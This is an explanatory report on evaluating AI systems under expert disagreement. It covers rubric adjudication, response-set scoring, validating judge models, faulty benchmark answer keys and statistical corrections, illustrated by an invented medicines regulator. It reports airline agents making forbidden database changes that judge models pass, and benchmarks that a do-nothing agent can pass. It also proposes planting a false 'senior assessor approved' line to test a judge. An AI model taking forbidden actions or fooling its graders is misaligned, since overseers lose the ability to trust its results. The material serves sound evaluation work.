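Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication could have resolved their psychiatrists' disagreements. The psychiatrists had already practised with the rubric together, and interviews suggested they understood it. Adjudication also assumes that there is a correct answer to discover, but one psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response." On boundaries, where alpha was −0.203, one psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 because the replies didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. A ruling for either side would require the other to give up a defensible clinical view.

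Goldfarb and colleagues are more optimistic. Forum AI's senior experts write standards, and other experts apply them independently. If alpha falls below 0.67, the senior experts look for ambiguities in the standards and revise them. A senior expert adjudicates individual disagreements. When reasonable experts disagree deeply, Forum AI asks a larger group to decide and takes a majority vote if that group can't agree.

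They tested this method on AI-written news answers, with two experts who hadn't written the standards. Alpha was 0.83 for the type of source an answer cited, 0.72 for whether the answer was politically neutral, and 0.65, just below the target, for the direction of any political lean. The neutrality figure has a 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.83, so true agreement on neutrality may also be below the target. These figures come from finished standards, so they don't show how much the revisions helped.

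This approach has also been used in mental health. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) trained six clinicians to use a detailed rubric on 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each. Alpha was 0.77, even though the subject was suicide risk, where the three psychiatrists had disagreed most. The rubric's developers had already decided some of the questions that divided those psychiatrists. For instance, a chatbot that never discloses that it is an AI gets "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", so clinicians would have to choose that rating whether they consider disclosure essential or unnecessary.

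The clinicians still weren't unanimous on about 25% of the items they rated. The most common disagreement was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", the two ends of the scale. Some of these disagreements may come from the scoring rule, because a single harmful behaviour determines the rating. If one clinician notices a missing crisis number and another doesn't, they can give the same item opposite ratings.

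A detailed standard can produce agreement without changing anyone's mind about what is good. That is useful when an organisation has the authority to set a standard and wants to know whether a system meets it. A driving examiner can record that someone broke the speed limit without agreeing with the limit. But the experts are agreeing about whether the system followed the rule, so an evaluator who presents their agreement as expert consensus on good care is claiming too much. Goldfarb and colleagues are careful about this, and don't claim that their definitions of neutrality are the only or best ones.

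Jafari and colleagues make a strong case that averaging or voting can't remove a conflict of values, but a weaker one that adjudication would have failed, because they didn't try it. Some of the disagreements may have been slips or misunderstandings that a short conversation would have resolved. Their raters had all trained in the United States, and none rated the same reply twice.

The regulator should adjudicate when assessors disagree about something it can check, such as whether one of them overlooked a table. When assessors follow different professional standards, the safety committee can choose one and publish its reasons. Sometimes the committee will also need to vote on what happens to a medicine, since it can't be both on sale and suspended. The vote decides only what the regulator does, so the case should remain contested in the reference standard. Otherwise, the panel will fail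 for agreeing with a minority of qualified assessors.

### Sorting out the eight disagreements

Suppose the regulator now investigates the eight signals on which its two assessors disagreed. In two, one assessor had misread a table and changed their answer after rereading it. In another, the assessors disagreed about whether "suspend" included a halt on new prescriptions only, so the regulator rewrote the instructions. Two files lacked liver-test results, and the assessors agreed once the manufacturer supplied them. In another, one assessor wanted a controlled study before suspending, while the other accepted a cluster of well-documented cases. The committee decided that well-documented cases were enough.

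Four of these six disagreements end in suspension and two in a decision to keep the medicine on sale. In the two disagreements that remain unresolved, the assessors accept the same estimates of harm but give different weight to patients who have no other treatment. The reference standard now has 10 signals that warrant suspension, 388 that don't and 2 that are contested. The regulator can calculate the panel's miss rate on the 10 and keep each assessor's response set for the 2 contested ones.

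If the panel saw the two files without their new liver tests, scoring the panel against a judgment that relied on those tests would be unfair. The regulator can either rerun the panel on the completed files or keep the original files and count a request for the missing tests as the correct response.

It should also report the original 60% agreement on suspensions. After the review, the assessors agree on 398 of the 400 signals, but by then they have discussed the files and the committee has made one decision for them. The 60% figure is a better guide to how often two assessors working alone would agree on next year's signals.

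### Whom the raters represent

A reference standard also depends on whose judgment the regulator asked for. Harvey and colleagues treat this choice as a source of error separate from the quality of any particular rating. If an evaluator wants to know what people prefer but uses a language model's ratings, the ratings come from the wrong population even if they look sensible.

Each of the panels above represents a fairly narrow group. The six clinicians in the suicide-risk study all worked for Spring Health, the company that employed most of the rubric study's researchers. Forum AI's bipartisan advisory board of former politicians, policymakers, journalists and academics is sensible for judging neutrality in US politics, but its standards may not be neutral elsewhere. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another panel of equally qualified experts might produce different labels. Jafari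 and colleagues note that patients, caregivers and community health workers may have their own views of how a chatbot should behave, and expect that including them would increase disagreement.

The regulator should not leave patients out of a question that concerns them just because including them would lower agreement. Its assessors are the right people to judge whether a liver-test result is abnormal or a study is badly designed, but they have no special authority over how much risk a patient with no other treatment should accept. For the two contested signals, the regulator could ask patients and their doctors that question and record their answers separately from the assessors'. If it asks only its own staff, it should describe the result as a test of whether the panel matches its assessors.

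## Collecting and scoring more than one defensible answer

The regulator's reference standard now includes signals with no single correct answer. To score a panel on these signals, the regulator must decide what to ask its assessors and how to combine their answers. Either decision can change which of two panels scores higher.

### Forced choice and response sets

Most rating forms use forced choice, which makes raters pick one option even if two seem equally good. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting response sets instead, where raters can tick more than one option. The approach first appeared in a draft called *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025).

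Suppose three assessors choose "strengthen the warnings" and two choose "suspend". All five might accept either answer, or each group might think the other's answer would harm patients. The votes are the same in both cases, and adding assessors wouldn't distinguish them. Guerdan and colleagues show that infinitely many patterns of response sets (the answers each assessor would accept) can produce the same forced choices.

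Where possible, they recommend a simpler remedy, which is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters exactly when to use it. That works for a yes-or-no question, but three recommendations can form seven response sets, so tick boxes are easier. The regulator could ask each assessor which recommendation they would make and which others they could defend to the safety committee. This takes longer but gives the regulator both kinds of data.

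### Ten signals scored four ways

Suppose the regulator is choosing between its current panel and a rival, and five assessors have judged ten signals. These signals and scores are invented too. "Warn" means "strengthen the warnings".

| Signal | Assessors' first choices | Assessors who accept each answer | Current panel | Rival panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | All 5 agree | 5 for that answer, 0 for others | Same answer | Same answer |
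| 5 | Warn 5 | Warn 5 | No action | Warn |
| 6 | Warn 3, suspend 2 | Warn 5, suspend 4 | Warn | Suspend |
| 7 | Warn 3, no action 2 | Warn 5, no action 3 | Warn | No action |
| 8 | Suspend 3, warn 2 | Suspend 4, warn 3 | Suspend | Warn |
| 9 | No action 3, warn 2 | No action 4, warn 4 | No action | Warn |
| 10 | Warn 3, suspend 2 | Warn 4, suspend 3 | Warn | Warn |

**Majority-label scoring** counts only the most common first choice as correct. The current panel scores 9 out of 10 and the rival scores 6.

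**Full-distribution scoring** gives each recommendation the share of assessors who made it their first choice, so "warn" earns 0.6 on signal 6 and "suspend" earns 0.4. The current panel scores 7.0 and the rival 7.2. The highest possible score is 8.0, because no recommendation can earn more than 0.6 on each of the last five signals.

**Set of acceptable answers.** A recommendation passes if enough assessors accept it. If three of the five assessors are enough, the current panel scores 9 and the rival scores 10.

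A defensible answer key gives each signal one of its acceptable answers. Signals 6 to 10 have two each, so there are 2^5, or 32, possible keys. Depending on the key, the current panel scores from 4 at worst to 9 at best, and the rival scores from 5 to 10.

The ranking changes. The current panel scores higher on majority labels because it agrees with the larger group on every contested signal, but its lead depends on four signals that were decided by three votes to two. If one assessor changed sides on each of signals 6 to 9, the current panel would score 5 and the rival 10. The current panel's one error was recommending no action on a medicine for which all five assessors wanted stronger warnings.

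To see whether the ranking is uncertain, it is better to compare the panels key by key than to check whether their ranges overlap. If both panels had given identical answers on every contested signal, their ranges would still overlap, even though the rival would lead by one under every key. Here the rival leads under 22 keys and the current panel under 10, so the ranking depends on the key. This doesn't mean the rival has a 69% chance of being better, because the keys aren't equally plausible. Some combine answers that no single assessor would give.

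If each signal has one correct answer, disagreement also limits how accurate the assessors can be. The regulator's original two assessors disagreed on 8 of the 14 signals that at least one of them would suspend. One of them must have been wrong each time, so they made at least 8 errors in 28 ratings, and their average accuracy on those signals was at most 71%. Any errors they shared would lower it further. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) argues that anyone who publishes an answer key made by disagreeing experts should report what the disagreements imply about the experts' competence.

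### Scoring against the spread of expert answers

Rankings also change on real data. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, object that majority voting treats an image that 6 of 10 experts call positive the same as one that all 10 do. They adapted two standard scores so that the first image counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. They compared four image models on each of nine tasks, such as spotting a collapsed lung on an X-ray. On several tasks, the best model changed when they replaced majority voting with the adapted scores. The models were few and fairly old, so the results are better evidence that the scoring method matters than of how often it would change a regulator's choice.

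*STABLEVAL* (2026) compares majority voting with a method that gives partial credit based on the probability that an answer is correct. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.824, and the largest difference was 0.148. In simulations, however, majority voting ranked systems correctly 99.5% of the time with three labels per item, and every time with nine. Voting works well when raters make random errors on questions that have an answer. A simulation requires a known correct ranking to check against, which contested cases may not have.

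The idea of carrying experts' uncertainty into the score goes back at least to *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023), which studied the diagnosis of skin conditions from images. Each dermatologist ranked the plausible conditions and left out the rest, producing an ordered response set. The usual procedure gave a condition one point for first place, half a point for second and so on, then treated the condition with the most points as the truth.

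Stutz and colleagues replace that single answer with "plausibilities", estimates of how probable each condition is. They choose how much to trust the annotators, then use a statistical model to draw many sets of plausibilities that fit the annotations. They score the AI system against the most probable condition in each draw.

For signal 6, a simplified version of the model with only two possible answers ranks "warn" first in about 66% of draws. If all five assessors had chosen "warn", the figure would be 98%. Counting each vote twice, to reflect more trust in the assessors, raises the 66% to 73%. The current panel would therefore score 0.66 or 0.73 on this signal instead of a full point.

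On the skin images, Stutz and colleagues found that the usual procedure severely overestimated performance, and that scores could change by several percentage points depending on how much they trusted the annotators. Nobody knows the right level of trust, so they recommend trying a range. The method also can't easily distinguish an ambiguous image from a careless annotator, so evaluators still need to find out why people disagree.

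The same problem affects systems that return a list of possible answers. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023), Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues used majority labels as the truth to set up a system whose lists should contain the right condition 72% of the time. The lists fell short of that target by 10% on average when checked against the experts' own annotations.

### Who decides what is acceptable

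A response set has to become a pass or a fail at some point. The evaluator counts the share of raters who accept an answer and compares it with a threshold. Changing the threshold changes the ranking of the two panels:

| Assessors who must accept the answer | Current panel | Rival panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 of 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 of 5 | 9 | 8 |
| All 5 | 6 | 5 |

No statistical test can determine which row is right. A low threshold allows recommendations that only a minority of assessors accept, while a high one allows only those that nearly all of them find acceptable. As with the failure limits, the safety committee should choose the threshold before it sees any scores. It could also set different thresholds for different answers, for instance by requiring four assessors to accept "no action" but only three to accept "warn".

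If all five assessors must accept an answer, signals 8, 9 and 10 have no acceptable answer, and every panel fails them. But if one assessor is enough, a single mistake can make an indefensible answer count as acceptable. If each assessor has a 5% chance of ticking an indefensible answer by mistake, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Requiring two assessors cuts it to about 2%. The lenient rule, which fails a panel only when no assessor would defend its recommendation, is therefore safer if it requires two defenders instead of one.

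### How forced choice can pick the wrong judge model

Evaluators usually choose a judge model by how often it agrees with human raters. Guerdan and colleagues tested this practice on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. They measured performance on tasks a judge would be used for, such as deciding which outputs to block or estimating how many are toxic. Judges chosen by agreement with forced-choice ratings, where raters pick one answer, performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets, where raters pick every answer they consider defensible.

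For example, suppose ten people rate a borderline comment. Eight think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable, and two accept only "not toxic". When forced to choose one answer, all ten pick "not toxic". One judge model accepts only "not toxic". A second accepts both answers but picks "toxic" when forced to choose. On forced choices, the first judge agrees with all ten people and the second with none, even though the second accepts the same answers as eight of them.

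Suppose a website blocks any comment that at least half of people think could reasonably be called toxic. Eight of the ten do, so the site should block this comment. The narrow judge would let it through, despite its perfect agreement score, and the other judge would block it.

Models differ in how they break such ties. On a task about the fluency of summaries, Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a model that had picked the unfavourable rating would also accept the favourable one. Their estimates ranged from 10% to 53% across three models. On the same task, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo on that basis would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. Both models are old, but newer ones also have to break ties.

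The evidence for the 31% figure is weaker than the evidence for the mechanism. The figure is the worst result, not the average, and the human ratings in these datasets were all forced choices. The researchers therefore had to assume how often people would have accepted a second answer, and they tried a range of values based on what the models did. Their remedy is easy to try, though. In their experiments, collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for just 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. A regulator with years of single recommendations on file could ask its assessors to revisit 100 of them.

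### When an expert scores no better than a guess

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, explain why a benchmark full of contested cases can fail to separate good systems from bad ones. Let p be the share of experts who choose the majority answer. If another expert from the same group behaves like the rest, that expert also has a probability p of choosing it, so

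expected accuracy = p

When experts split three to two, a new expert scored against the majority answer should get about 60%, and someone tossing a coin between the two answers about 50%. The expert's advantage disappears as the split approaches even. If 60% of experts choose the majority answer in each case, an expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more on 100 cases, compared with a 99% chance if 90% of experts choose it.

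They checked this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the reference answers, and three other radiologists and several AI models were scored against the majority. These are the accuracies for spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers:

| Radiologists behind the majority answer | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
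| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| All X-rays | 500 | 93% | 72% |

The model trails a radiologist by 26 points on the unanimous X-rays and by 5 on the most disputed ones. The gap still shows in the overall figures because most of these X-rays were unanimous. On a test made up mainly of disputed X-rays, the model would have looked almost as good as a radiologist. The mix of X-rays can also distort comparisons between models, since the older Gemini 2.5 looked better than Gemini 3 on the most disputed X-rays and worse on the unanimous ones.

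Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend splitting results by how strongly the experts agreed, and reporting the number of cases, the number of raters and the share of positive cases in each group. The share of positive cases matters when positives are rare. For enlarged hearts, they report a 35-point gap between radiologists and Gemini 3 in F1, a score that combines missed cases with false alarms, on the 162 X-rays where the experts were unanimous. But only about six of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few images could account for most of the gap. Scores on the regulator's suspensions would have the same problem.

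Splitting also requires enough raters. If experts as a whole are evenly divided between two answers, two raters will agree half the time, and the evaluator will classify the case as settled. Five raters would all agree only one time in 16.

Elangovan and colleagues say that scoring against the full distribution has the same problem. Their proof covers only majority labels, but they are probably right about close splits, since a system that always predicts 50–50 is close to a true split of 60–40. Response sets help a little more when there are several options. On signals 6 to 10, a panel that picked one of the three recommendations at random would give an unacceptable answer a third of the time. But if the assessors accepted every option, scoring with response sets couldn't distinguish an expert from a random guess.

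### Does accepting several answers excuse poor decisions?

The rival panel scored 10 out of 10 for acceptable answers, even though it disagreed with most assessors on four signals. A panel that tossed a coin to choose between the acceptable answers would also have scored 10. This is arguably a low standard for a decision about suspending a medicine.

Some of this worry goes away if the regulator excludes answers that too few assessors accept. That rule caught the current panel's error on signal 5, but it doesn't guarantee that accepted answers are right. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined skin images that both AI models and dermatologists tended to misclassify. The dermatologists' agreement with the recorded diagnosis, measured by kappa, fell from 0.61 on ordinary images to 0.08 on these. If a biopsy or later data can settle a case, the regulator should use that result instead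 of a response set.

The regulator should also ask both the assessors and the panel for their reasons. Suppose three assessors accept "warn" on signal 8 only because some patients have no other treatment. If the rival recommends "warn" because it misread the death rate, that misreading counts as a failure even though the answer is acceptable. Asking assessors to justify each box they tick also discourages them from ticking all three to save time.

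Reporting contested signals separately stops them from hiding errors on the settled ones:

| | Current panel | Rival panel |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 5 settled signals | 4 | 5 |
| Acceptable on the 5 contested signals | 5 | 5 |
| Matches the majority on the 5 contested signals | 5 | 1 |

One error in five is far too little evidence for choosing a panel, but the table shows the committee the options it would be choosing between. A supplier can't raise the figures in the first row by arguing that contested signals have many good answers. The regulator should also publish how many signals it classed as contested, because every panel would look better if that number grew.

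A panel can give an acceptable answer on every signal and still be biased overall. If it always chose the most lenient answer that assessors would tolerate, it would pass on each signal while consistently favouring manufacturers over patients. The regulator can check for this by counting how often the panel is stricter or more lenient than the majority. The rival was stricter on signals 6 and 9 and more lenient on 7 and 8, which shows no sign of bias in either direction, but four signals could reveal only a very strong bias.

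## Checking the grader: answer keys, judge models and rule-based checks

The regulator's assessors can't read everything the panel produces, so software will have to do some of the grading. That software makes mistakes too, and the regulator needs to know which ones before it relies on the scores. (All figures about the regulator and its panel remain invented.)

### What each grader sees

Evaluators use four main kinds of grader, which work from different evidence:

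| Grader | Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The final state of the database and the gold answer | How the agent got there |
| Judge model | The transcript and tool calls, sometimes with the policy | A forbidden action in a conversation that went smoothly |
| Rule-based check | The recorded actions and a rule about which are allowed | Anything the rule doesn't cover |
| Human reviewer | The policy, transcript, tool calls and database changes | Details buried in a long record |

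Im gives an example in which the graders disagree. A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking, but the policy doesn't allow the agent to do so. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The answer key fails the episode because the database shouldn't have changed. The judge model passes it. The rule-based check compares only whether the request should lead to a database change and whether one happened. It fails the episode and identifies the error as a forbidden change.

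Answer keys can also pass episodes they should fail. If an agent cancels a booking without checking whether the customer qualifies, and the customer happens to qualify, the final database will match the gold answer. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues, who studied the same airline tasks and found hidden policy violations in 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database, even when the final state was correct.

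### How often the graders disagree

Im used two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, as agents on 90 airline and retail tasks from tau2-bench. Each model attempted every task three times under each of four safeguard settings, for 2,160 episodes in total. GPT-4.1 mini also graded each transcript twice, without access to the gold answer or the airline's or shop's policy.

The judge repeated its own verdicts 98.2% of the time but agreed with the answer key only 56.2% of the time. When the two disagreed, the judge was nearly always the more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the key failed, and failed only 17 that the key passed.

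The 120 episodes that Im and a colleague labelled help show which grader was right. They judged correct handling, policy compliance, and whether the agent was right to change the database or leave it alone. They then discussed the 62 episodes they disagreed on and settled on final labels. After weighting the sample to represent all 2,160 episodes, Im found that the answer key matched the human label for correct handling 82% of the time, compared with 58% for the judge. The judge passed work that the humans failed in about 40% of episodes, and failed work that they passed in about 2%.

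No automated grader did well on policy compliance. The answer key, the rule-based check and the judge (with or without the policy) agreed with the human labels on 60% to 67% of episodes. A program that always answered "compliant" would have agreed on 69%. The human labelers also found this question hard, and initially agreed with each other on only 65% of episodes.

The judge passed all 11 of the labelled episodes in which the agent had made a forbidden database change. Because Im's software had shortened the longer transcripts, Im ran the judge again on the full versions, and it still passed 10 of the 11. With the policy added to its instructions, the judge passed all 11 on both the shortened and the full transcripts.

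### A stronger judge and a simpler check

GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, so Im tried two stronger judges on the labelled episodes, again with full transcripts. The last column covers the 55 episodes that the people had marked correct on all three questions:

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
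| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule-based check | 0 | 2 |
| Answer key | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model, was clearly better than the others when it didn't have the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but also marked 40 of the 55 correct episodes as failures. A grader that failed every episode would also catch all 11, so the catch rate means little without the number of false alarms. All the judges came from one company and only 11 episodes contained a forbidden change, so a newer model or a better prompt might do well.

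The rule-based check's perfect score is weak evidence of its reliability, because it could not have missed any of the 11 episodes. Im counted an episode among them if the people judged the database decision wrong and the benchmark had expected no change, and the rule uses that same expectation.

A fairer test uses the 53 episodes in which the people found any fault with the decision to change the database or leave it alone. The answer key marked 40 of these as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy marked 34, and the rule marked 24. In 25 of the 29 episodes the rule missed, the agent should have made a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. The rule is still useful because it needs no model and caught more failures than GPT-4.1 mini, which caught only 6.

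It does need one gold label for each task, which is whether the database should change. Im suggests a live service could specify this for each type of request. That works if the answer is the same for every request of a given type, but whether an airline should cancel a booking often depends on the fare and the customer's reason.

The regulator has the same difficulty. It knows that no reviewer agent should ever email a manufacturer, so a program can check the log of every signal for such emails. But the regulator can't write a rule for which signals should lead to a suspension, because that is what it wants the panel to work out. Rule-based checks are best for actions that are forbidden in every case.

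### When the answer key is wrong

The answer key did best in Im's comparison, but keys can contain serious errors. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers two main ways a benchmark can go wrong: it can lack task validity or outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can succeed only with the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, and outcome validity if a passing score shows that the agent really succeeded.

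In one test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. That was more than an agent built on GPT-4o passed. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct response leaves the database unchanged. An agent can pass these tasks without being able to read the policy or look up a booking. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on building automatic checks for agent tasks, found the same weakness in tau2-bench, where the official check for 24 airline tasks can't distinguish a correct run from doing nothing.

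When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, they found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. For answer keys that compare final states, the checklist asks whether the key:

- includes every final state that counts as a success;
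- checks parts of the database that the agent should have left alone;
- requires more than a trivial change.

It also recommends writing a program that solves each task, to prove the task is possible, and investigating odd results such as strong agents failing easy tasks. The regulator could also run its own do-nothing test by scoring a program that recommends "no action" on every signal.

Some of tau-bench's gold answers were also wrong. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, checked its tasks by hand. In one task, the gold answer gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allowed this only after the agent had changed or cancelled the booking, and the customer wanted neither, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Another gold answer accepted a booking with no bags but rejected one with three free bags, although both were allowed. Rabanser and colleagues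 report that the audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

After the corrections, GPT-5's airline score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, moving it from last to first among the three models tested. Cuadron and colleagues had also clarified vague customer instructions, so wrong keys don't explain the whole rise. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) isolates the effect of wrong keys better because it also reports scores after removing only the tasks that had them. Before the removal, an agent that reviewed its own work scored 44.8%, and one that simply called tools scored 42.4%. Afterward, the first scored 51.7% and the second 55.3%. Gaps this small on 50 tasks could be due to chance, but removing those tasks would have changed which agent a developer chose.

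In a second audit, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reached a similar total, finding faults in 25 of the 50 tasks before they learned of the first audit. The two audits agreed on 20 faulty tasks and disagreed about nine, so even the errors in an answer key can be contested. Kirgis and colleagues also measured how often agents passed a task on all five runs. The average across 13 models was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the clean tasks, which implies under 2% on the faulty tasks.

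The second audit looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and its instructions to the models that helped with the search covered only failed runs. This is a good way to find answer keys that fail correct work, but it can't find keys that pass incorrect work, so scores on the cleaned tasks may still be too high. Auditors should also read a random sample of passes. Cuadron and colleagues say that the errors persisted in tau2-bench, so some of the gold answers in Im's study may be wrong too. Its 2026 successor, tau3-bench, includes more than 75 task fixes, according to the software vendor Future AGI.

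### Why a wrong key makes an agent look overconfident

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Suppose an agent says it is 90% confident on each of 100 tasks and gets 90 right, but the answer key is wrong on 20 of the tasks, including 18 that the agent got right. The agent loses credit for those 18, so its score falls to 72%. It looks overconfident by 18 points even though it was well calibrated.

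Rabanser and colleagues saw this pattern when they compared all 50 airline tasks with the 26 clean ones. Accuracy was higher on the clean tasks. Among their reliability measures, predictability improved most, especially calibration. Consistency didn't reliably improve. This makes sense because a wrong key can mark the same correct answer wrong on all five runs, and their measure counts five failures as perfectly consistent.

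A developer who trusted the faulty key might train the agent to report 72% confidence. The agent would then be underconfident and might send correct work to staff for unnecessary checks. The regulator could cause the same problem by scoring contested signals against a single majority answer, because a panel that was confident in a defensible minority answer would look overconfident.

### Validating a judge model

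A judge model needs its own test before anyone uses its scores. The steps below combine advice from Kirgis and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues and Im with some additions:

1. Choose one property and define it precisely. Kirgis and colleagues start with a broad question and narrow it by reading transcripts. "Is the panel's summary good?" might become "Does every figure in the summary match the file?"
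2. Check that the judge receives all the evidence. In Im's study, a model that checked actions in advance rejected a valid order change five times, mostly because it couldn't find the order's status. The status began at character 950 of a record that the software had cut off at 800.
3. Have people label outputs that nobody used when writing the judge's instructions, without seeing its verdicts. If they could defend more than one verdict, let them tick several, since Guerdan and colleagues found that forced choices can favour the wrong judge.
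4. Count false passes and false alarms separately, and compare the judge with one that passes everything.
5. Try to fool it. For example, the regulator could insert a sentence into a bad summary saying that a senior assessor has approved it.
6. Record the model version, instructions and settings, and repeat the validation if any of them changes, because a judge's standards can drift.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend a balanced sample for the human check, with similar numbers of outputs from each of the judge's categories. This gives people enough examples of a rare category, but it can make the judge's alarms look more reliable than they are. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good outputs. In a test with 100 failures and 100 good outputs, 90 of its 100 alarms would be correct. In a year of 400 signals with eight failures, it would raise about 46 alarms, and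 only about seven would be correct.

### Correcting a judge's score with a small human sample

Even a biased judge can help estimate a pass rate if people check a random sample of its verdicts. Suppose a judge passes 92% of 1,000 outputs. People then grade another 100 outputs chosen at random from the same source. The judge passes 90 of these and the people pass 80, so the judge's pass rate is 10 points too high on the checked outputs. Prediction-powered inference subtracts that difference from the large sample's result:

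corrected pass rate = 92% − (90% − 80%) = 82%

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with several alternatives. The method doesn't require a good judge, but people must check a random sample of outputs. If staff had checked only suspicious-looking outputs, the 10-point difference wouldn't apply to the rest. Evaluators can use a balanced sample only if they reweight it to match the full set.

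The variance of the corrected rate, which determines the width of its confidence interval, is

p(1 − p)/n + d/m

where p is the judge's pass rate, n is the number of outputs that only the judge graded, m is the number that people also graded, and d is the variance of the difference between the judge's verdict and the people's. Suppose all 10 disagreements were false passes. Then d is 0.10 − 0.10², or 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval is about 76% to 88%. The people's 100 grades alone would give 72% to 88%, so the judge has narrowed the interval by about a fifth.

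Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 100 outputs graded by people. If people graded 400, the interval would narrow to about 79% to 85%, whereas having the judge grade 100,000 outputs instead of 1,000 would barely change it.

A judge that makes mistakes in both directions can make the estimate less precise. If it wrongly passed 15 of the 100 and wrongly failed 5, the corrected rate would still be 82%, but the interval would be about 73% to 91%, wider than the one from people alone. The PPI++ variant avoids this by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts are poor predictors of the people's. Chen and colleagues found that their version, which is equivalent to PPI++ for pass-or-fail grades in large samples, beat the plain method across a wide range of simulations.

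An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, estimates how often the judge passes good outputs and how often it fails bad ones, then uses those rates to adjust the measured pass rate. If all 10 disagreements were false passes, it would give 84% here instead of 82%. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, it has higher variance than prediction-powered inference.

### Rare failures and disputed labels

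This correction works for a pass rate of around 80% but does little for very rare failures. Suppose the panel makes a grave error on one signal in 400, and assessors check a random 100 signals from a large pool. There is a 78% chance that the sample contains no grave errors, in which case the assessors cannot see the judge miss one. If the judge also raised no false alarms in the sample, the correction would be zero, and the "corrected" rate would equal the judge's original rate. If the sample included one grave error that the judge missed, the correction would add a full percentage point, which is four times the true rate.

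The regulator could have assessors read every signal that the judge or a rule flags, plus a random sample of the rest, and weight the results to account for the sampling. This should find more failures for the same amount of reading. But if the judge and the rules miss the same kind of error, as GPT-4.1 mini missed nearly all the forbidden changes, those errors will be among the unflagged signals, of which the assessors read only a few.

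Prediction-powered inference also treats the human grades as correct. The interval from 76% to 88% accounts for chance in the selection of outputs for human grading, but not for how differently other qualified people might have graded them. This matters for questions like policy compliance, where Im and a colleague still disagreed on roughly a quarter of episodes after clarifying their criteria.

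When assessors disagree for defensible reasons, the regulator should calculate a corrected rate for each position. If one group would pass 80 of the 100 checked outputs and another would pass 70, the corrected rates are 82% and 72%. Having the judge grade more outputs won't narrow that gap.

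## Testing without an answer key

Software engineers often have to test programs without knowing the correct output. They can use metamorphic testing, which means running a program on several related inputs and checking that the outputs relate to each other as they should. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that credits the idea to Chen, gives the example of a program that labels the mood of a sentence. Replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change the label, whatever the right label is. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) recommends the method for software built on language models because developers rarely have enough labelled answers.

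The method also suits contested cases. Assessors who disagree about suspending a medicine may still agree that the decision shouldn't depend on the order of the pages in the file. (The regulator, its panel and their figures remain invented.)

### Six tests for the medicines panel

| Test | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the case | Submit the same file five times | The same recommendation every time |
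| Reword it | Paraphrase the instructions and case reports | The same recommendation |
| Reorder the evidence | Move the study that found no harm from first to last | The same recommendation |
| Change an irrelevant detail | Give the file a new reference number | The same recommendation |
| Change a decisive detail | In a file that led to a proposal to suspend, show that viral hepatitis caused every liver failure | The panel stops proposing suspension |
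| Compare related answers | Ask separately whether to suspend the drug and whether its benefits outweigh its risks | Two answers that fit together |

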